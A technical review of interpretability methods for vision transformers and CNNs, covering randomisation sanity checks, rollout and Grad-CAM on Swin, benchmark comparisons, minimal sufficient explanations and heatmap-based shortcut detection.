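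On several networks, all older than the vision transformer, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every activation function, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. People had found these maps convincing because they expected the evidence for a bird to be at its edges.

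With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel differences from a baseline image, so the input's outline appears in the map whatever the network does. A user who looks only at the map's brightness could miss that its evidence for and against the class has become meaningless.

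Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

### Noise passes, and faithful maps can fail

It is tempting to rank methods by how much their maps change, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this goes wrong. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

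$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a small area, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. With variances of 1 and C₂ = 0.01, it is 0.005. A fresh set of random numbers therefore gets a nearly perfect result, and methods with noisy maps have an advantage over methods with smooth ones.

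Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, nothing above them can, whether the upper layers are trained or random, so the water should get a low score in both cases. Skip connections preserve more still. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. In their own occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat plain gradients, although they had looked worse under randomisation. The two kinds of test evidently measure different things, but occlusion has its own faults, so this doesn't settle which methods are better.

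Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, of which only one determined the label. On these pictures guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients, because its maps favoured the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. When a picture has only one object, the maps for both networks may outline it because there is nothing else to outline.

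Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34. The second drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures how widely a map's scores spread over a histogram, using the entropy ξ, and computes the relative increase once all the weights are random:

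$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random model}) - \xi(\text{trained model})}{\xi(\text{trained model})}$$

A map of random numbers has about the same entropy before and after the model loses its training, so it scores close to zero instead of getting the best score. The measure assumes that a faithful map becomes more complex after that loss, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the definition of faithfulness. Both repairs were tried only on convolutional networks.

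### Weight randomisation on transformers

The criticism probably applies to DeiT as well. Each DeiT layer adds its output to the tokens, so a layer with random weights disturbs their earlier content without erasing it. Also, the cascade's first step randomises only the final classifier, which can't change the maps from methods that don't use the classifier, such as rollout.

In published results for transformers, heatmap methods mostly pass the randomisation test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-Small three at a time from the top, and its maps lost their structure. *T-TAME* (2024), which trains a small attention network to explain a classifier, reports that the map for an example image changed abruptly and bore very little resemblance to the original once the whole classifier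 was random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which builds a transformer with its own patch scores, found a low rank correlation between the original and randomised maps and a somewhat higher ordinary correlation.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after. It uses only 32 photographs of pets. Because of the absolute value, a map whose signs all flip counts as unchanged, and unrelated noise again gets the best score. *Playing the network backward* avoids SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections, but one of its replacements is rank correlation, which is also near zero for noise.

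*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and Zhang and McMillan's optimised masks illustrate why. The constrained masks passed because they lost the shape of a sea lion as VGG16's layers were randomised. The unconstrained masks would very probably pass too, because a pattern that produces the label "linnet" with one set of weights is unlikely to do so with another.

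## Do methods that work on DeiT also work on Swin?

RISE and occlusion need only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so they run on Swin unchanged. Rollout doesn't, because it relies on a class token, attention between all patches and a grid of constant size, and Swin has none of these.

### Carrying attention through a shrinking grid

Swin has no class token, but this is easy to work around. Swin classifies an image from the average of its 49 final tokens, so one can combine those tokens' rows instead of using the class token's row.

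Rollout can also handle Swin's windows, although *HiLRP* describes it as undefined once attention is windowed. Swin's first stage has 64 windows, each with its own 49×49 attention matrix. One can place these along the diagonal of a 3,136×3,136 matrix, fill the rest with zeros, and put the tokens back in their original order after each shift. But the second stage has only 784 tokens, because every four tokens are merged into one. A 784×784 matrix can't be multiplied by a 3,136×3,136 one, so rollout needs a rule for handling the merge.

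Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, propose such a rule for Transformer-MM, which multiplies attention by its gradient and keeps the positive products. Within each stage, they build a matrix R whose rows describe what each token has collected from the others. When four tokens merge, the new token's row is the average of their four rows. If f stands for this averaging and R_i for the next stage's own matrix, the update is

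$$R \leftarrow R_i\, f(R)$$

The paper's formula has the two factors in the opposite order, but the matrix sizes don't match in that order. Finally, the method sums each column, which gives one score for every token at the stage where the calculation began.

Suppose tokens a, b, c and d are about to merge, and b, c and d have each taken in some information from a. The four tokens' rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.4, 1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0, 1). Averaging the rows gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a gets twice as much credit as each of the others. However, Swin concatenates the four tokens' vectors and applies a learned linear map instead of averaging them. If that map used only d's vector, the merged token's row should be (0.4, 0, 0, 1), which gives d 2.5 times as much credit as a.

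The first maps that Nguyen and colleagues made this way put all the attention on the four corners of the image, where they found that the tokens had unusually high variance. Layer normalisation divides each token by its standard deviation before attention, so a token with a standard deviation of 8 enters attention at an eighth of its size, while the residual path carries it at full size. To account for this, they divide each column of a layer's matrix by the standard deviation of the corresponding token, then rescale the matrix so that its entries add up to 1 before adding the identity.

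The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent. The first two columns are areas under the accuracy curve.

| Model and version | Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, no correction | 43.17 | 57.11 | 39.06 |
| Swin, corrected | 37.83 | 62.11 | 49.38 |
| Swin, corrected, with one more layer | 35.98 | 66.87 | 54.19 |
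| ViT, no correction | 17.32 | 54.61 | 58.34 |
| ViT, corrected | 17.10 | 55.40 | 62.95 |

The correction helps much more on Swin than on ViT. But the Swin maps cover only the end of the network, so these results don't test averaging across all three merges. The results also don't include Grad-CAM or a random ranking on Swin, so it isn't clear that the adaptation is worth the effort.

Relevance propagation can handle merging without averaging. *HiLRP* applies LRP's ordinary linear rule to the learned map that follows the concatenation, so a merged token's relevance goes mostly to the tokens that contributed most to it. Sorting tokens into windows only changes their order, so it needs no rule. On five models with shrinking grids, using gradients wherever AttnLRP has no rule made the relevance either vanish or grow several times too large. The faulty maps still did well in localisation tests,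 because a map has a highest-scoring point even when its scores add up to zero.

### Grad-CAM and the 7×7 grid

Grad-CAM suits Swin better than DeiT because Swin's logit is a linear function of its averaged final tokens, which is the situation Grad-CAM was designed for. The disadvantage is low resolution, since the map has only 49 cells and interpolation enlarges them 32 times in each direction. An object that covers 18% of the photograph has an area of about nine cells, and a bird's head may fit inside one.

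Nishankar and colleagues point out that Swin's shifted windows don't cause the resulting square blocks. PVT-v2 and MaxViT, which also have 7×7 final grids, show the same blocks without shifted windows. Computing Grad-CAM from Swin's 14×14 stage would give smaller cells, but the scores would no longer split the logit directly among the cells.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. DeiT isn't among their eight models, but ViT-B/16 has the same basic architecture. The others are:

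- ResNet-50, a convolutional network
- Swin-B
- PVT-v2-B2, which shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention
- MaxViT-S, which alternates between local windows and a sparse grid across the whole image
- MobileViT-v2, which combines convolutions and attention
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2, which replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear form

Six of the methods use gradients at the input: plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, VarGrad takes their variance, and GradientSHAP uses these gradients to approximate Shapley values. The other methods are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE, LIME, rollout and AttnLRP. The last two run only on ViT-B/16, because the published AttnLRP code has no rules for the other models' attention.

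All maps explain the predicted class. By chance, a map would score about 0.6 in the pointing game and 0.18 for energy with the exact outlines.

| Method | ViT-B/16, pointing | Swin-B, pointing | ViT-B/16, energy | Swin-B, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
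| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not applicable | not tested | not tested |
| Rollout | 0.64 | not applicable | not tested | not tested |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect pointing score on Swin-B in large part because the boxes are large and central. Only about half of its map lies on the object. *HiLRP*, which has the same lead author, reports that a fixed central blob also gets a perfect score.

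A 7×7 grid doesn't guarantee good Grad-CAM maps either. EfficientViT-B2 also has a 7×7 grid, but Grad-CAM's pointing score on it is only 0.55, below chance. In a check on 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied only about half as much across the image as Swin's, so the highest point may be a poor guide to where the object is.

The benchmark also measures max-sensitivity, or how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Rollout on ViT-B/16 scored 0.090, the steadiest result of any method on any model, but its maps are nearly flat and barely beat chance in the pointing game. VarGrad was extremely unstable on Swin-B, scoring 73.5. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that noise might push tokens across window boundaries. This can't be right as stated, because a token's window depends on its position, which pixel noise doesn't change.

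### Why does Grad-CAM++ fail on ViT?

Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 in the pointing game on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over all positions, whereas Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight. With S for the logit and A_ij for the channel's value at position (i, j), the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S}{\partial A_{ij}^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 S}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 S}{\partial A_{ij}^3}}$$

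Nishankar and colleagues blame the denominator, which can pass through zero. If the second derivative is 1 and the sum is −1.9, the weight is 1/(2 − 1.9) = 10. A slight change in the sum to −2.1 makes the weight −10. They argue that the denominator crosses zero more easily with global attention, where every token affects the class token through the same softmax, so the sum has many terms of both signs. They expect windowed attention to produce fewer terms and a more stable denominator.

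They reran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 images to check the instability. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median max-sensitivity of 2.03, a mean of 18.1 and a worst value of 523, while Grad-CAM's median was 0.24. On Swin-B, both medians were 0.18. This is convincing evidence that Grad-CAM++ is unstable on ViT-B/16. The absolute values depend heavily on the code and layer, though. Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in the rerun.

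The explanation for Swin is weaker. The benchmark computes Swin's maps from the final grid, after the last attention layer. Only averaging and a linear classifier follow, so the second and third derivatives of the logit are zero whether the earlier attention was windowed or global. Implementations use powers of the first derivative instead, which avoids dividing zero by zero. On ViT-B/16, the maps come from a point before the last attention layer, so the choice of layer may matter more than the windows. But the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because MaxViT's maps also come from its final grid, and Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images on that model.

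### Do the rankings carry over?

The methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of the eight models, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of about zero, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

Method rankings on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B match more closely than the average suggests. For the 11 methods that run on both, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.48, which rises to about 0.91 without Grad-CAM++. Most methods that localise well on a plain ViT therefore also localise well on Swin, at least on photographs with large central objects.

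The methods' faithfulness rankings, by contrast, are almost uncorrelated between ViT-B/16 and Swin-B (about −0.06). The benchmark estimates faithfulness by hiding pixels 448 at a time and comparing the change in the output with the map's scores. Faithful methods may differ between the models, or this measure may be too noisy to identify them. After correction for testing five measures, the differences between methods on this one just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

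The other measure, faithfulness correlation, does not separate the methods. It changes 224 pixels at a time, repeats this 20 times per image, and correlates the total heatmap score of the changed pixels with the change in the output. A test across the eight models gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would arise more than half the time if all methods were equally good.

The settings help explain this. Changing 224 of 50,176 pixels affects less than 0.5% of the photograph. With only 20 repetitions, correlations between unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, roughly the same as the standard deviation the researchers found across images, so a single image's score is mostly chance.

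Some of the published numbers also seem to come from fewer than 1,000 images. In the columns for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 pointing scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. With 1,000 images, about half should end in an odd digit. The average faithfulness correlations range from −0.072 to 0.085, although chance variation over 1,000 images should be only about 0.007. With 50 images it would be about 0.033, which fits the range much better. If some columns are based on 50 images, the smaller differences within them mean little.

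Nishankar and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because the models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. They also note that they used a single random seed, only 20 repetitions for faithfulness correlation instead of the usual 100, and three noisy copies per image for max-sensitivity. With eight models, their test can detect only large differences in rank, so they don't claim a reliable order for methods that rank close together.

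### Different models, different methods

Applied studies often pair each model with a method that suits it and compare the deletion scores. This can make the worse method seem better. With the two bird classifiers, a perfect ranking on one had a worse deletion score (0.375) than a flawed ranking on the other (0.25).

Nguyen and colleagues' table shows the same problem. The corrected maps look much worse on Swin than on ViT when the most important pixels are removed first (35.98 against 17.10), but better when the least important are removed first (66.87 against 55.40). The most likely reason is that Swin stays accurate for longer as pixels are removed, regardless of which ones.

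Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied classifiers that recognise patterns of failed chips, such as rings and scratches, in wafer maps. These maps are 64×64-pixel pictures of the chips on a silicon disc, marked by whether each chip passed its tests. ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion score of 0.211. With Grad-CAM, Swin-Tiny scored 0.432 and two convolutional networks scored 0.495 and 0.525. The scores are averages over three training runs and 594 test images per model.

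This seems to favour rollout, but the study also includes controls that make it much more informative. The table shows deletion scores for one training run (lower is better). The first three columns give the scores when pixels are replaced with zero, the background value in these pictures.

| Model and method | Heatmap | Random order | RISE on the same model | Heatmap, with blurred replacements |
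|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Random orders score about the same on all four models, so differences between the models don't explain rollout's lead. When the replaced pixels are set to zero, rollout's map does rank the pixels better. RISE does well on every model, which shows that Swin and the convolutional networks also had decisive pixels that Grad-CAM missed. This is unsurprising on Swin, because the images are so small that its final grid has only 2×2 cells, and Grad-CAM can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer.

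Comparing methods properly requires running them on the same model. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, it scored 0.492, slightly worse than random. They conclude that rollout's advantage comes from the method and not the model. But they computed Grad-CAM at the last transformer layer, and their example map is blank. As in DeiT, the classifier doesn't use this layer's output patch tokens, so their gradients are zero. The score of 0.492 may therefore come from blank maps, and it is little evidence of how Grad-CAM performs at a suitable layer.

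Rollout's lead also disappears with blurred replacements, perhaps because blurring leaves part of a compact defect visible. It disappears again on photographs of defective industrial products, where the plain transformer was a pretrained DeiT-Tiny. Rollout on DeiT-Tiny scored 0.770 there, worse than Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny (0.509) and on both convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a faithfulness score as describing a combination of model, method and replacement, and don't claim any method is best in general.

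In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient rollout, which weights attention by its gradient, on each model. They used 520 pictures of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, calculated from their results, so higher is better.

| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient rollout |
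|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeiT | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Barekatain and Glocker conclude that Grad-CAM is better on all four models. Their numbers support this for DeiT and DINO, but not for ViT and Swin on blood cells. The deletion test alone favours gradient rollout on ViT and Swin in both datasets.

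They also call DINO with Grad-CAM the most explainable combination, which is again a comparison between models. DINO had the lowest deletion scores, but its confidence may just fall faster whichever pixels are removed, and the study has no random ranking to rule this out. The models also differ in size, since the ViT is a base model while DeiT and Swin are the smallest versions.

Swin's Grad-CAM result on blood cells, with a deletion score of 0.82 and an insertion score of 0.52, is odd enough to suggest an error. If both tests replaced missing pixels in the same way, reversing the map's ranking of pixels would swap the two scores and make the result one of the best in the study. Either Swin relied on the background of these pictures, or something went wrong in computing the map. Swin's gradient rollout scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how the method handled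 Swin's windows and merged tokens.

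## What do highlighted patches show about the evidence for a class?

A heatmap gives each patch its own score, so it doesn't show how a classifier combines patches. The bird classifier that needs only one of the two parts and the one that needs both therefore get the same Shapley heatmap. Searching over sets of patches can distinguish them, because it tests each classifier with only a particular set visible.

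### Minimal sufficient explanations

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used such a search to compare transformers with convolutional networks. They divide each image into a 7×7 grid. Each of the 49 cells measures 32×32 pixels, so it covers four of DeiT's patches or one of Swin's final tokens. A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of cells N that keeps at least 90% of the class probability while none of its smaller subsets does:

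$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\,f_c(I), \qquad f_c(n) < 0.9\,f_c(I)\ \text{ for every } n \subsetneq N$$

Here f_c(I) is the probability for the complete image I, and f_c(N) is the probability when a blurred copy of the image replaces everything outside N. One image can have many such sets, and they can differ in size.

Both bird classifiers give the complete image a score of 0.9, so at a 90% threshold a set of patches has to score at least 0.81. The either-part classifier gives the head alone 0.8, which is just too low, so both classifiers have the same single explanation, the head and wing together. At an 85% threshold, a set would need only 0.765. The either-part classifier would then have two explanations, the head alone and the wing alone, while the both-parts classifier would still have one.

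At the 90% threshold, the classifiers still respond differently when part of the explanation is removed. Jiang and colleagues call a proper subset of a minimal sufficient explanation a sub-explanation. One sub-explanation, the head alone, keeps 89% of the full score in the either-part classifier and 22% in the both-parts classifier. Two sub-explanations keep at least half the full score in the either-part classifier, and none do in the both-parts classifier.

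Trying every subset of the 49 cells would take about 5.6×10¹⁴ runs per image, so Jiang and colleagues use beam search, following *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020). The search starts with the few cells that an ordinary heatmap ranks highest. At each step, it extends each set by one cell in up to 15 ways, preferring cells with high heatmap scores, then runs the classifier on the new sets and keeps the best five. It continues until the sets reach the threshold. The classifier's output determines whether a set is sufficient, but the search can miss an explanation made of cells that the heatmap ranked low.

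Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGG, a convolutional network, with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. About 80% of the images had an explanation of at most ten cells. When they took cells in order of their Grad-CAM scores, ten cells were enough for only about 50% of the images.

Fewer images had several separate explanations. With the widest search, 79% of images had only one if explanations couldn't share any cells. If they could share one cell, 59% had one and about 31% had two to five. The paper also reports averages of 1.87 and 4.51 explanations, which are too high to fit these percentages. The percentages are probably more reliable, since *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also found more than one explanation in about 30% of 5,000 images when explanations could share one cell.

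### Compositional and disjunctive classifiers

Jiang and colleagues applied the search to the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They then deleted cells from each explanation one at a time, following every branch until the score fell below half the full image's score. The table gives averages per image, except for size, which is the average number of cells per explanation. ResNet-50-C2 is a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers but no attention.

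| Model | Explanations | Size | Sub-explanations keeping at least 80% | Sub-explanations keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2 | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |

They call Swin-T and DeiT-S compositional. These models base their confidence on many cells, so it falls gradually when a few are lost. A disjunctive model can base its confidence on any of several small combinations of cells. Its confidence drops quickly when one combination loses a cell, but can stay high if another combination is still visible. Distilled DeiT-S fits this description well, with more and smaller explanations and far fewer sub-explanations than ordinary DeiT-S.

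The newer ResNet-50-C2 is a much clearer example of disjunctive behaviour than the original ResNet-50. The original has few sub-explanations, but it also has fewer explanations than Swin-T or DeiT-S, and its explanations are only slightly smaller than theirs.

The labels also depend on the threshold. At 90%, the either-part bird classifier looks compositional, because it has one explanation whose parts each keep most of the score. At 85%, it looks disjunctive, because the same two parts count as separate explanations.

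A few images can dominate the large averages in the last column. A set of eight cells has 254 non-empty proper subsets, so 8.9 explanations of exactly that size could have at most about 2,260 sub-explanations. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must therefore come largely from images with much bigger explanations, or from counting the same subset again when different orders of deletion lead to it. Average explanation size doesn't account for the whole difference in counts. PiT-S, another transformer, has explanations of 7.49 cells, close to ResNet-50's 7.28, but it has 3,862 sub-explanations while ResNet-50 has 297.

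Distillation reduces the number of sub-explanations by more than random variation between training runs can explain. Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S three times with distillation and three times without. They found an average of 3,731 sub-explanations without distillation (standard deviation 1,257) and 432 with it (standard deviation 65).

### Normalisation matters more than attention

ConvNeXt-T has no attention but had 5,360 sub-explanations, so a network can behave compositionally without attention. To find what causes this behaviour, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with a series of changes. First they reduced each layer's reach, using 3×3 filters in ConvNeXt-T and 4×4 attention windows in Swin-T's first two stages. Then they replaced layer normalisation, which rescales all the components of a token together, with batch or group normalisation. Batch normalisation,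 common in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately, using its values across many images. Group normalisation rescales several channels together within one image.

These are the average numbers of sub-explanations that keep at least half the score:

| Model | Original | Shorter reach, layer normalisation | Shorter reach, group normalisation | Shorter reach, batch normalisation |
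|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Shortening the reach removed about 40% of the sub-explanations in both models. Switching from layer to batch normalisation then removed 78% of the rest. Swin-T still used attention after this change, but its number of sub-explanations was much closer to a ResNet's than to its own original value. Accuracy changed little, falling from 81.1% to 80.6% in Swin-T.

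Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate the prediction because it normalises each channel separately. In the last block of each model, the strongest channels did stand out more with batch normalisation. This fits the explanation, but they didn't test whether suppressing those channels would increase the number of sub-explanations. Normalisation can't be the only factor affecting that number, since distillation reduces it by about 80% in DeiT-S without changing the normalisation.

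Differences in the models' confidence could also explain part of the difference. Suppose a two-class model favors the correct class by 4 logits on the full image and by 2 on a partial image. The probabilities are 0.982 and 0.881, so the partial image keeps 89.7% of the full-image probability and just fails the test. If a second model doubles every logit, it makes the same predictions from the same evidence, but the partial image now keeps 98.2% and passes. Models that use evidence in the same way can therefore have explanations of different sizes. Repeating the search after matching the models' confidence would show how much this matters.

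### How much does the blur contribute?

A blurred cell still contains colour and coarse shape. If a model can use that information, its score will fall slowly as more cells are blurred, and the model will look compositional. Jiang and colleagues checked for this in four of their models by replacing the hidden cells with zeros instead of blurring them.

| Model | Size, blur | Size, zeros | Sub-explanations keeping at least 50%, blur | Sub-explanations keeping at least 50%, zeros |
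|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

With zeros instead of blur, Swin-T still has the most sub-explanations, but its lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from a factor of 24 to a factor of 6. Its explanations also become smaller than ResNet-50's, so the claim that it needs more cells depends on the blur. Jiang and colleagues suggest that zeros may also weaken the evidence for rival classes, which would let Swin-T reach a confident prediction with fewer cells.

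When hidden cells are filled with zeros instead of blur, the two models with thousands of sub-explanations lose more than 80% of them, while the other two lose at most about a fifth. Much of the apparent compositional behaviour may therefore be an ability to use blurred surroundings. The check did not include DeiT-S or the models with different normalisation, so it isn't known whether batch normalisation would have as large an effect with zeros. For DeiT-S, dropping the tokens of hidden cells would avoid the choice between blur and zeros, since each cell contains exactly four patches.

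### Cross-testing

Two models can need the same number of cells and still rely on different parts of the picture. Jiang and colleagues test this by using one model's heatmap to choose which pixels to show a second model first. If the second model's confidence in the class rises quickly, the pixels that matter to the first model also support the class in the second.

The heatmaps come from iGOS++, which optimises a mask of 28×28 cells for the first model. The second model then takes the insertion test, starting from a blurred image. Because some models are more confident than others in general, Jiang and colleagues rescale the insertion score s:

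$$\bar s = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where t is the second model's average confidence on complete images and b its average confidence on fully blurred ones. A score of 1 means that the model was on average as confident during the insertion as on the complete images.

| Model tested | Map from ResNet-50 | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S | Map from distilled DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.926 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
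| Swin-T | 0.818 | 0.943 | 0.788 | 0.835 |
| DeiT-S | 0.854 | 0.848 | 1.008 | 0.946 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.995 |

Every model does best with its own map. This is partly because iGOS++ optimised the map for that model, and the mask may contain patterns that work for no other. A fairer comparison uses a map from a second copy of the same architecture, trained from a different random start. Swin-T scored 0.943 with its own map, 0.869 on average with a map from a second copy, and 0.788 with DeiT-S's. About half of the drop from its own map to DeiT-S's therefore also appears between two copies of Swin-T. The rest is better evidence that the architectures use different features.

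Jiang and colleagues projected the scores of 19 models onto a two-dimensional plot, where older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers formed rough clusters. Individual scores don't always follow these groups. For example, Swin-T does better with ResNet-50's map than with DeiT-S's, even though DeiT-S is also a transformer.

ResNet-50's maps work fairly well for every model in the table, while ResNet-50 does worse with maps from Swin-T and DeiT-S. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which newer models also use. But the maps may also differ in shape, and a map that reveals one large connected region could help any classifier.

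Distillation makes DeiT-S's maps more useful to ResNet-50, raising its score from 0.758 to 0.844, which makes sense because the teacher was a convolutional network. But distillation also makes the maps more useful to Swin-T, raising its score from 0.788 to 0.835, so only part of the improvement is specific to convolutional networks. The effect doesn't depend on blur, since ResNet-50's score also rose with a zero baseline, from 0.451 to 0.574.

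### Heatmaps as evidence of shortcuts

These experiments show which regions are enough for the model to predict a class, but not whether people would want the model to use those regions. A shortcut is a cue that appears with a class in the training data but is unrelated to what the class means, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. A heatmap can suggest that the model uses a shortcut, but confirming this requires changing the cue and checking whether the class score changes.

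In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) make a heatmap by removing each of ViT-B's 196 patch tokens in turn and recording how much the probability of the correct class falls. They divide the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. Some photographs got high ratios because the most influential patches lay on a watermark. In these cases, the intervention confirms that the watermark affected the prediction, but one photograph can't establish that the model relies on watermarks generally.

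The ratio is less reliable for small objects. Among correctly classified images, the averages were highest for "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). If a box covers two patches and all the drops are random, the largest drop will fall outside the box 99% of the time. Context can also be legitimate evidence, since the keys around a space bar help identify it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their scores against known shortcuts.

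A striking map can be misleading without such an intervention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head in the eighth layer of ViT-B that strongly favoured the top-left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, often where there was text. When they painted over the corner to match its surroundings, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in these images and stayed about the same in the others, so the content of the corner does attract the head's attention. DeiT-B had a similar head.

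This doesn't show that the text affects the diagnosis. In a ViT trained to classify X-rays, switching off this head changed 4.9% of predictions on the affected images and 5.2% on the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads must carry the same signal. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that makes little use of the text. They also found the head in a model trained only on ImageNet, so it can't have originated as a shortcut learned from hospital data. Comparing the diagnosis before and after painting over the text would test the text's effect more directly.

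Heatmaps can also miss a shortcut that the model has learned. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognise sheep by a small marker planted in the training images. When it misclassified a test image of a sheep without the marker, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The map couldn't show the cause of the mistake because the marker wasn't in the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training data and found that heatmaps were little help to users who didn't know what to look for, especially when the cue was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

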